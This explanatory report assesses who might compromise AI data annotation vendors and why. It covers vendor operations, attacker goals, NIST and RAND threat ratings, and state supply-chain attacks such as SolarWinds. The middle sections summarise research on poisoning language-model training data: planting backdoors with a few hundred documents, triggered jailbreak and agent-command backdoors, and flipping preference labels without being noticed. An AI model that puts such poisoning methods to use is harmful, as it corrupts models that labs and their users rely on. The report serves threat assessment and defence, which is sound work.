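# Who might compromise an AI data annotation vendor, and why

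## What annotation vendors do and what they hold

An AI data annotation vendor supplies AI developers with human-made training data. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn from an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the internet. This gives them broad knowledge but doesn't make them reliable assistants or competent at professional work such as accounting. Developers add those skills in a later stage called post-training, using material that the internet mostly lacks, such as examples of good work, people's judgements of the model's own attempts, and simulated offices where the model can practise. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they buy much of this material from vendors. Some of the best-known vendors are the American companies Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and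 Turing. The people who produce and check the data are called annotators, and most of them are contractors.

Buying data this way creates a security risk because the vendor learns what its client wants, and the data it delivers shapes the client's model. Compromising a vendor means gaining the ability to read or change its data against its clients' interests. An attacker who only copies information commits theft, while one who changes training data so that the resulting model behaves differently commits tampering, which researchers also call poisoning.

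### One order, from request to training run

An order usually starts with something a model cannot do. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a cycle in which labs run experiments to find a gap, ask a vendor for data to fill it, and then come back with the next gap. A lab that wants its model to do better at corporate finance, for example, has to tell the vendor which tasks to cover, how hard they should be, what format to use and what counts as a good answer. Some buyers also run their own simulation software and have vendors fit their tasks, scoring functions and records of step-by-step reasoning to it, according to the blogger seanzcai in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to use particular software frameworks in most fields and has built a platform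 for dealing with vendors.

The vendor then recruits annotators. Annotation used to be low-skilled piecework for a crowd, but Mercor's chief executive says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that labs began to want teams of engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers around 2024. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows one annotator, under the pseudonym Katya. A job advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera about her CV. Some weeks later Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, underwent a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She joined a chat channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might put to a chatbot. For each question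 they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled.

Katya's colleagues were producing two of the main kinds of training data. The ideal answers are demonstrations, which are examples for a model to imitate. The lab adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make it more likely to write similar answers. The lists of criteria are rubrics, which turn an expert's sense of quality into a checklist that a second model can use to grade many thousands of answers without asking the expert again.

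In her next job, she scored conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. She rated how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone fitted. Preference labels come from similar work. An annotator reads two or more model answers to the same question and picks the best. The lab uses many such choices to train a scoring model that predicts which answer people will prefer, then trains the main model to produce answers that score well.

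For the finance order the lab would probably also want a training environment, which is a simulated workplace or task with automatic grading. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, divide an environment into the actions the model can take, the files and software that determine what those actions do, and a set of tasks, each with a prompt and a grader. In one of their examples, the model must build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. Software engineers build the copy, and professionals from the field design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. For one recent test suite, Dagher reports, Mercor assembled 256 professionals with nearly 13 years' experience on average, who spent five to ten days building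 simulated firms with internal files. A plain copy of a website costs about $20,000, a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack costs around $300,000, and a single task mostly costs $200 to $2,000.

Before delivery, someone has to check that the tasks work. A task that the model always or never solves teaches it nothing, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. One founder described having a second annotator solve a task blind to prove it was solvable. Builders also go through many rounds of looking for ways a model could earn a high score without doing the job.

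Once training begins, the model attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and the lab updates the weights to reinforce whatever the successful attempts had in common. The lab may also use the same environment to test models, or save the successful attempts for another model to imitate. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, itself a vendor, assumes that each task is used five times across research and production runs, and calls that conservative. Kourabi and Patel say that labs keep the website copies they buy and reuse them for future models. A delivered item, sound or faulty, can therefore keep affecting models long after the contract and the annotator's job have ended, and the vendor often cannot tell how it was used.

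Supplying data to a lab can involve many people besides the lab and the vendor it contracts with. Crossing Hurdles was a recruiter. Environment companies hire overseas developers to copy websites. Vendors also reach annotators through platforms with other names. The encyclopedia article *Surge AI* lists Data Annotation, Task Up and Get Hybrid as subsidiaries of Surge, and the feature *Feeding the machine* describes Scale's counterpart, Remotasks. The personal website of rosikand mentions brokers who introduce small data start-ups to researchers at the labs. The lab may never have heard of these people, but any of them may know something about an order, and some can alter the product.

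### What the vendor ends up holding

| Stage of the order | What the vendor holds | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The client's instructions and its standard for a good answer | Copy the lab's training methods |
| Recruitment | Annotators' identity documents, CVs, interviews and payment details | Defraud annotators, or pick out ones to bribe or coerce |
| Writing and building | Finished demonstrations, grading rules and environments | Train a rival model on them |
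| Judging | Answers from unreleased models, sometimes users' conversations | Gauge a model before its release |
| Delivery | The power to change what the lab receives | Alter what the model learns |
| Repeat orders | A history of what each client asked for, and when | Infer the lab's plans |

The labs' own behaviour suggests that they take the last row seriously, even though it may look like the least valuable. After Meta bought into Scale AI, several other labs mostly stopped ordering from Scale, and Kourabi and Patel say they did so to keep Meta from the data they demand most. Barber and Denain list the confidentiality of training priorities among the reasons labs bring the work in-house. Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, argues that the data shows where American capabilities are heading. Fenkell works for Scale, which markets itself to the US military as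 a vendor that refuses Chinese customers, so the argument serves the company. Still, an actual order supports it. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, retelling a Forbes investigation, mentions that the Chinese company Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, from which a reader could learn something about Tencent's plans.

There is less public detail about unreleased model outputs. Kourabi and Patel confirm that contractors grade model answers and give feedback on the errors. The grading is meant to change the model, so the answers will often come from an unreleased version. A lab can limit the exposure by keeping the work on its own systems (OpenAI has an internal platform for contractors, Feather), but the annotators still have to read the answers.

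Vendors routinely accumulate annotators' personal data because they have to identify the people they interview, vet and pay remotely. They may also track how annotators work. The privacy group noyb is filing complaints over how Scale's platform Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026).

The value of being able to change deliveries depends on how well labs check them. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese feature on the industry, reports that labs now measure how a model performs with and without a purchased dataset, and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. It also reports that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, after finding substantial problems in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it examined. This is only indirect evidence, since the test was public and not a vendor's delivery,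 but it shows that honest mistakes can survive in graded tasks that many experts use. Comparing performance with and without the data would catch a worthless dataset, but it seems much less likely to catch a small deliberate change in a good one.

### A large market with a few large sellers

There is no agreed figure for the market's size, but the companies' revenues indicate its scale. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from companies that build general-purpose models, reports 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), puts its network at more than five million experts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Far fewer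 work at any one time. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day.

Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and 110 employees the year after. Contrary Research credits it with more than a million labellers and experts, which leaves very few permanent staff per outsider. Figures for Scale's revenue in 2024 run from $870 million in *Feeding the machine* to $1.5 billion in Sacra's *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure*, and either would be a poor guide to 2026, given how many labs have left. Sacra also estimates $300 million for Turing and, for Handshake, $1.1 billion a year at the rate of April 2026. Handshake's figure is gross, so it includes money that the company passes on to its experts. (Mercor pays out roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors.)

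Four US firms hold more than 75 percent of the market for training environments, according to an industry count that Dagher cites without naming the firms. That figure is plausible but uncertain, and it depends on how the market is defined. Futurum Group's *Mercor’s Acquisition of Deeptune* puts Scale's share of a wider segment, "AI data and feature services", at only 7.6 percent on revenue of $1.13 billion, which implies a segment of about $15 billion. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments at the start of 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers.

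China has its own vendors. One of them, UniPat, was reportedly negotiating a valuation of $2.5 billion in September 2026, when it was less than a year old. Even so, the six largest Chinese labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American vendors, according to Forbes. Forbes got this rough figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives.

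Vendors' customer lists overlap heavily. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers of Mercor. All three also buy from Surge, as do Microsoft and Meta. An attacker inside either vendor could therefore reach several competing labs in one operation, and could compare their orders to see what each is working on. Foody writes that Mercor's lab customers and corporate clients draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure. If a vendor sells the same environment to several labs, one alteration to it could reach them all. Mercor was founded only in 2023 and its revenue grew by 70 percent in a year, so it probably defends itself less well than the labs it serves, though this is a presumption.

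Some practices limit what an attacker could gain from compromising a single vendor. Most environment companies sell under exclusive contracts, for which labs pay four to five times the ordinary price, so an altered environment would often reach only one lab. Annotators such as Katya do not know whose model they are training. Anthropic appears to spread its orders over more than a dozen environment vendors, which exposes it to more companies but gives each one less of its work. OpenAI is building its own data team. An attacker at a twenty-person start-up would learn about one client's interest in one kind of task, while the same effort at Mercor or Surge could yield far more.

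### Four ways to compromise a vendor

Intrusion means breaking into the vendor's computer systems. In March 2026, Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, one that reaches its target through a company or product the target relies on, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. Infiltration means placing or recruiting a person inside the vendor. For example, an intelligence service could have one of its own people take a job as an annotator under a false identity. Ownership means buying enough of the vendor to see or steer its work. Other labs feared this when Meta took its stake in Scale AI.

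Pressure means threatening something the vendor needs. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US congressman Michael McCaul said vendors wanting government contracts must stop working for China. That demand was lawful, public and about whom vendors sell to, but a government that a vendor similarly depends on for income could demand its files.

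The attackers who might use these routes fall into five classes: states, criminals, insiders, competitors and ideological groups.

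## What attackers could want and how to rate them

To decide which of these classes is most dangerous to a vendor, an assessor has to work out what each could want from the vendor and how able it is to get it. Goals come first, because two attackers can copy the same files for different reasons. An extortionist soon tells the vendor about the theft, while a spy hopes the vendor never finds out.

### Eight goals and the access they need

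The entries in this table are judgements based on how labs order data and how vendors deliver it, and a particular case may differ.

| Goal | Access needed | How long the attacker must stay hidden | What discovery costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a rival's methods | Reading a client's instructions, grading rules or finished data | Until the files are out, and preferably until a model has trained on them | Lawsuits and lost customers, though the knowledge remains |
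| Gathering intelligence | Reading a long run of orders, or answers from unreleased models | As long as possible | The source dries up, and the lab may change its plans |
| Extortion | Copying or locking anything the vendor would pay to protect | Until the demand | Before the demand, the ransom; afterwards, a risk of arrest |
| Degrading a model | Changing a large share of a delivery | Until the lab has trained on it | The lab discards the data and may drop the vendor |
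| Planting a backdoor | Changing a small number of items | Through training, testing and release, until the moment of use | The lab removes the backdoor and looks for others |
| Shifting a model's opinions | Changing many preference labels, or the grading rules, on the chosen subject | For as long as the shift has to last | The lab retrains the model, and the scandal discredits the cause |
| Publicity | Copying or defacing anything that makes a story | Until publication | Prosecution, but not failure, since the attacker wants the breach known |
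| Undeserved pay | An annotator's own account | Until payment, and longer for repeat earnings | The account and any unpaid wages |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that stolen know-how can be worth more than a stolen model because the thief can apply it to every later model. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it would get little direct use from it, but could still sell it. The report's definition of know-how includes methods of post-training and data curation but excludes raw datasets, so a lab's instructions to its vendor could count, while a batch of finished answers mostly would not. A rival that mainly wants to save money may still prefer the finished answers, since it can train on them at once.

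An attacker who wants to learn a lab's plans needs access for longer than one who wants to copy data, since a year of orders reveals more about those plans than a single order. This attacker also has a good reason not to change the data, because every change is another chance for someone to notice.

Attackers who want extortion payments or publicity end up announcing their attacks, so they are probably overrepresented among known incidents. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A list of known breaches is therefore weak evidence that spying on vendors is rare.

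Annotators who want pay for work they haven't done need the least access of any attacker. They might have a chatbot write the "ideal" answers, or click through comparisons without reading them. They don't intend to harm the model, but the lab still trains on bad data, and an investigator who finds it may at first suspect sabotage.

The chipmaker Intel (2015) published a list of attackers' motivations that is useful for checking these goals. Some motivations closely match a goal, such as notoriety (publicity) and personal financial gain (extortion or undeserved pay), but coercion and disgruntlement match none. An annotator acting under threat pursues the goal of whoever is threatening them, and an angry employee might leak files, spoil data or do both. An assessor should record the motive separately from the goal, since the motive is often a better guide to whom an attacker could recruit.

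### How much data tampering requires

Three of the goals depend on changing data: degrading a model, planting a backdoor and shifting a model's opinions. The amount of data an attacker must change determines who could carry out the attack. If a few hundred items are enough, a handful of annotators could pose a threat. If the attack requires changing a fixed share of everything the lab receives, the attacker has to control whole deliveries.

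*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who tampers with the human feedback used in post-training. The attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request containing a secret signal. This backdoor gives the attacker much more power than earlier ones, but it is significantly harder to plant with common techniques.

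*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers at the time usually described poisoning as a percentage, which made large models look safer, because even 0.1 percent of an enormous dataset is more than most attackers could supply. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest of these got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data,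 the text from which a model first learns. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular signal appeared.

The backdoor seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. 250 documents worked at every model size, even as the amount of clean text grew, while 100 documents did not work. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

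This result has several limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest harmful behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. A model with 13 billion parameters is small for a frontier lab. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the signal made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Annotation vendors also mainly supply data for the later stages of training.

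In a test closer to a vendor's business, the same study fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on example answers, including poisoned ones that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a signal was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Without the signal, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model trained on clean data. A lab that compared models trained with and without the dataset would probably miss such a change. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply such data, but say the feasibility of this is less well studied.

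Training a model to do something more dangerous took far more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that issue commands to a computer, and tried to make them issue an attacker's command in response to a signal. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then post-trained each model on clean demonstrations, preference labels and practice tasks. They counted a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at a prompt.

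The test poisoned 0.1 percent of the text, or roughly half a million documents. The largest agent then produced the command on 92.7 percent of prompts with one type of signal and 10.5 percent with another. It almost never did so without a signal, and its ordinary abilities were intact. The attacker's skill mattered a great deal, since poisoned documents written in a different style lowered the 92.7 percent to 3.2 percent. The amount of poison also mattered, as 2,500 documents with the weaker signal gave a success rate of only 1.4 percent, though that figure comes from a single training run.

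The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to backdoors in general. But Hu and colleagues also found that the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 percent at 4 billion, and it is unknown where that trend stops. Clean post-training also failed to remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues assume that post-training data is usually private and safe, but a compromised vendor would make that assumption false. There would probably also be less later training on clean data to weaken changes made at that stage.

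Preference labels seem to follow a different rule. *SAFER* (2025), a paper about the scoring models that labs train on such labels, summarises earlier experiments. In one, poisoning 0.5 percent of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor. In another, flipping 0.3 percent of the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, was enough to manipulate a model. Even 0.3 percent of a million comparisons is 3,000 labels.

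Theoretical work also suggests that the number grows. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, consider an attacker who can only flip existing labels and wants to turn the model into a particular target model. For a simplified class of models, they prove that hitting the target exactly requires

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

Here ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest data pulls the model away from the target, and β is a training setting that scales the effect of each label. The further the target is from what annotators prefer, the more flips the attacker generally needs. Because g adds up the pull of every honest label, the minimum number of flips also tends to rise with the size of the dataset. The attacker can't reach some targets by flipping any number of labels. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that attackers who add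 new comparisons instead need a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

The difference probably arises because the attackers want different things. A backdoor depends on a signal that honest data hardly ever contains, so almost nothing in that data contradicts it. An attacker who wants a model to favour one side of a political dispute has to outweigh all the honest labels about it. This is an inference, since none of these researchers compared the two goals directly. If it is right, shifting opinions takes much more access than planting a backdoor, except on subjects so obscure that few honest labels cover them. Degrading a model's overall performance probably takes even more access, and is the change a lab's ordinary tests are most likely to catch.

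Skill can also reduce the number of labels an attacker needs to flip. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) models the attacker as a malicious annotator and shows that many crude attacks could achieve the same effect with fewer flips. However, it assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset. An ordinary annotator can't, but an intruder in the vendor's systems might.

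Honest preference data is also noisy, which can help hide a dishonest annotator. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Odd labels are therefore poor evidence of malice. Labs may be able to tolerate some of them, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods meant to withstand a limited number of flipped labels, including deliberate ones.

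The annotator Katya spent hours on each task. If each demonstration took three hours, one person would need 750 hours, or nearly 19 full working weeks, to produce 250 poisoned ones, and Katya's project stopped after two days. Someone who could edit finished deliveries might change as many in an afternoon. The number of poisoned items therefore matters less than whether the attacker has to produce them one by one or can alter other people's work.

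None of these experiments altered a rubric or the automatic grader in a training environment. Altering either could have more effect than altering a label, because a single rubric can affect the scores of thousands of answers. For now, any estimate of how much an attacker would need to tamper with an environment vendor's products is a guess.

### NIST's list and scales

The second step is to rate the attackers. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is a widely applicable starting point. It sorts adversaries into individuals, groups, organisations and nation-states. Individuals may be outsiders or insiders, with separate entries for trusted and privileged insiders. Groups may be ad hoc or established, and organisations may be competitors, suppliers, partners or customers.

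The entries for organisations are the most useful part of the list for an annotation vendor, because someone who thinks only of hackers would miss them. A competitor could be another vendor, a supplier could be a recruitment firm or software company, and a partner could be a broker. A customer could be a lab that wants to see what its rivals order from the same vendor. The list has no entry for criminals or ideological movements because it sorts attackers by how they are organised, not by what they want. NIST also lists accidents separately from adversaries, a useful reminder that a faulty grading rule may be an honest mistake.

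NIST then rates each adversary on three scales, here in shortened form.

| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can keep up continuous, coordinated attacks | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function; hides only as far as the goal requires | Persistently pursues one organisation, drawing on reconnaissance and earlier attacks; may focus on its suppliers or partners |
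| High | Sophisticated, with significant resources; can coordinate several attacks | Wants to undermine critical functions, or be in a position to do so later; very anxious to stay hidden | Persistently pursues one organisation and particular employees, drawing on reconnaissance |
| Moderate | Moderate resources and expertise; can carry out several attacks | Wants to obtain or change specific sensitive information; tries to stay hidden | Persistently pursues specific valuable organisations, using public information |
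| Low | Limited resources, expertise and opportunities | Wants sensitive information or disruption; does not worry about detection | Looks for easy targets among a class of valuable organisations |
| Very low | Very limited resources, expertise and opportunities | Wants to disrupt or deface; does not worry about detection | May have no particular target |

The main strength of this scheme is that it rates an attacker's capability separately from their interest in the target. A powerful state that has never heard of a vendor would score very high on capability and very low on targeting, while a furious former employee might be the reverse. The scales cover tampering as well as theft. An attacker at the top of the targeting scale may focus on the target's suppliers, as when someone attacks a vendor to reach a lab.

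The intent scale is harder to apply because it combines the damage an attacker wants to do with how much the attacker fears discovery, and the two often don't go together. A spy who reads a vendor's orders for ten years wants specific information, which suggests a moderate rating, but is as anxious to stay hidden as an attacker rated high. An annotator who cheats for pay also fears discovery, but wants neither information nor disruption and so has no natural place on the scale. The guide also describes most intent in terms of a presence in the target's computer systems, which an attacker who works through a bribed annotator may never need.

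NIST attaches numbers to the levels (10, 8, 5, 2 and 0, or bands from 0 to 100), but cautions in the same guide that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement. On the 100-point scale, "moderate" covers everything from 21 to 79. Two careful assessors could easily give the same attacker different levels, so adding up the numbers is not a reliable way to rank attackers, and the reason for each rating matters more than the number.

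### RAND's five levels

RAND tried to make ratings more concrete in *Securing AI Model Weights* by defining five levels of operational capacity (OC). Each level describes roughly how many people and how much time and money an operation could have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions and apply them to the theft of know-how.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
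| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
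| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Two assessors are more likely to agree when they can use budgets and staff numbers. The levels apply to an individual operation rather than the attacker's total strength, so a half-hearted attempt by a capable hacking group counts as OC2. According to the definitions, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a vendor could face one without being among a state's most important targets.

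Each level also has a matching set of defences, so a vendor can use the scale to decide what to protect against. When RAND's experts judged which attacks were feasible, they assumed the victim was an average technology company with only commonplace security. That probably fits a young vendor better than a frontier lab.

Attackers rated at a low level can still pose a serious risk. The 20 experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought several kinds of attack were feasible even at OC1, including those that exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. These attacks rely on the defender's mistakes and need little skill. The experts worried most about human intelligence, or getting information by recruiting or deceiving people. That concern is at least as serious for a company with thousands of temporary contractors.

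RAND made the levels to assess the theft of model weights and deliberately left the poisoning of training data out of its catalogue of attacks, which is a large limitation here. The 2026 extension is still mainly about keeping information secret. It lists vendors with access to information as a route of attack, so it suits a thief who wants a client's instructions, but it covers attackers who want to change the data much less.

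The difference matters because tampering requires different resources from theft. A lab can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, so a thief may need a large team to reach them. Someone hired as an annotator can change some data without breaking in. But to make a backdoor that survives training, the attacker would probably need machine learning expertise and the computing power to practice the attack. RAND's definitions refer to security professionals, spies and physical operations, but do not count machine learning expertise separately.

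OC3 is also very broad. RAND acknowledges grouping organised criminals with insiders because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the defences partly differ. A vendor therefore can't use the level alone to decide which of the two to worry about.

### One case rated both ways

Suppose a small vendor wants the grading rules a larger competitor has written for a corporate finance order. A manager at the small vendor finds one of the project's annotators on a professional networking site and offers $5,000 for copies.

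The attacker is a competitor organisation on NIST's list, working through an insider. Its capability is low because it has limited means and a single opportunity. Its intent is moderate because it wants specific sensitive information and would like to avoid a lawsuit, but would be low if it didn't care about discovery. Its targeting is also moderate because it picked out one company from public information, but would be high if it had spent weeks studying the project's staff.

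By RAND's measures of people, time and money, the plot is OC2, which means one competent person with a few weeks and less than $10,000. But OC2 attackers start with no access to the target, and the manager is buying access. RAND puts insiders in OC3, the same level as a famous criminal group with ten professionals and a million dollars. That seems too high for this plot, because RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of a research team, and this annotator can see only one project. OC2 fairly describes the plot's means, though OC3 better explains why it might work.

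If the manager asks the annotator to alter the grading rules instead of copying them, the RAND level stays the same, because it measures only the attacker's means. NIST's rating for intent also stays at moderate, unless the manager hopes to ruin the competitor's business. But the likely victim is now the lab that will train on the altered rules, not the competitor. Neither rating reflects this change, so the assessor has to record what the annotator can read and change alongside whichever rating is used.

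## How states have used suppliers to reach their targets

An attacker at the top of NIST's targeting scale may go after a target's suppliers instead of the target. The best-documented examples come from software, where states have several times altered a company's product to reach its customers. An annotation vendor also delivers something its customers build into their own systems, so these cases are a useful guide to how a state might choose a vendor to compromise. They are a less reliable guide to what the state could do next, because training data behaves differently from software.

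### SolarWinds

By October 2020, Russian intelligence had spent months using Orion, network management software sold by the Texas company SolarWinds, against the company's customers. Orion monitors activity on a customer's network and manages the devices connected to it. US federal agencies used it widely, and a SolarWinds executive told analysts that October, "We manage everyone's network gear," according to VOA.

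The attackers broke in as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit agency. Nobody has established how, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* gives three likely explanations: an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or a deceived employee. The attackers studied the company for at least nine months. They read staff email and copied files that probably contained source code. They also moved a file that may have held data from the customer portal, which records customers' names, addresses and Orion servers. They may therefore have known who the customers were before they altered anything.

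In October 2019 the attackers tested whether they could insert their own code into SolarWinds's Orion software. From February 2020 they inserted a back door, a hidden way into any network running Orion. They added it on the system that assembles the finished software, so SolarWinds's stored source code stayed clean. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the firms investigating for SolarWinds, found that the attackers had worked hard to avoid causing errors, which would have led the developers to investigate. SolarWinds then signed the altered updates as genuine and published them.

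About 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through it. News reports often wrongly gave 18,000 as the number of organisations hacked. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on machines without internet access, where the back door could not work. In the remaining cases, the attackers could see which organisation's network each copy was on and decide whether to continue, as FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes.

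The government's count is similar. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, quotes White House official Anne Neuberger saying the attackers had reached at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The two counts may not cover the same victims, since the campaign also used other routes. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (Ramakrishna, 2021), SolarWinds' new chief executive told the Senate that the company was one of many suppliers the attackers had used, and perhaps not the most important. He had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but he cited outside experts for the claim.

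Attacking more customers would have taken more work and increased the risk of discovery. FireEye found that the attackers often set up servers for a single victim and disguised them to blend in with that victim's network. The victims it knew of were governments and companies in consulting, technology, telecoms and raw material extraction, across four regions. Neuberger also warned that some of the technology companies made products that attackers could use to reach more victims. The attackers may have chosen some of the supplier's customers partly because those customers were suppliers themselves.

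SolarWinds says the attackers removed their code from its systems in June 2020. They had gone undetected for about 22 months when FireEye, a security company, found an intruder in its own network that November and traced the problem to Orion. According to Neuberger, US intelligence agencies had missed the attackers largely because the agencies cannot see into private companies' networks.

Even the campaign's starting date took a long time to settle. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), published four months after the discovery, still gave it as September 2019. Later evidence put the start eight months earlier. Early accounts of a breach at a vendor are likewise likely to understate how long the attackers were inside.

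The US government took about as long to name the attackers. In January 2021, CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) said only that they were likely Russian and were gathering intelligence. In April, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021) named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, with high confidence. The Russian government had denied involvement. The fact sheet does not present the evidence, but FireEye's researchers later reached the same conclusion and merged their file on the attackers with the one on a known SVR group.

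The White House also said that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems, but there is no public sign that it disrupted any. This illustrates why an assessor should rate capability and intent separately.

### Other attacks through suppliers

Three years earlier, a different Russian agency had used a supplier to cause widespread damage. M.E.Doc is an accounting program that Ukrainian companies use to deal with the tax authorities. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* says that 80 percent of the country's businesses use it. Attackers put a back door in its updates in April, May and June 2017. The back door collected each organisation's name and registration number, so they could have picked out a few victims, as the SVR later did. Instead, on 27 June, they used it to release NotPetya, a destructive program that looked like ransomware but left victims no way to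 recover their files. It hit more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine and spread around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* says that three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion: a Pennsylvania hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and an American drugmaker. The six officers, who belong to Russia's military intelligence agency, have not stood trial. Talos noted that the attackers had given up a way into most Ukrainian businesses, and suspected that they already had, or could easily get, similar access to the targets they cared about most.

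In 2023, hackers linked to North Korea compromised one supplier to reach another. 3CX makes a phone app for offices and advertised more than 600,000 business customers. The security firm Mandiant found that a 3CX employee had installed a tampered copy of X_TRADER, a discontinued program for financial traders made by a different company. The hackers worked their way from that employee's computer to 3CX's own product. Mandiant had never seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another. As with SolarWinds, the attackers seem to have pursued very few of the customers they could reach. Another security firm, Kaspersky, found a more advanced follow-up tool on fewer than ten machines and noted that the attackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. An annotation vendor could be compromised the same way, since it also relies on other companies' software. Mercor's breach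 in 2026 came through LiteLLM, a free software package.

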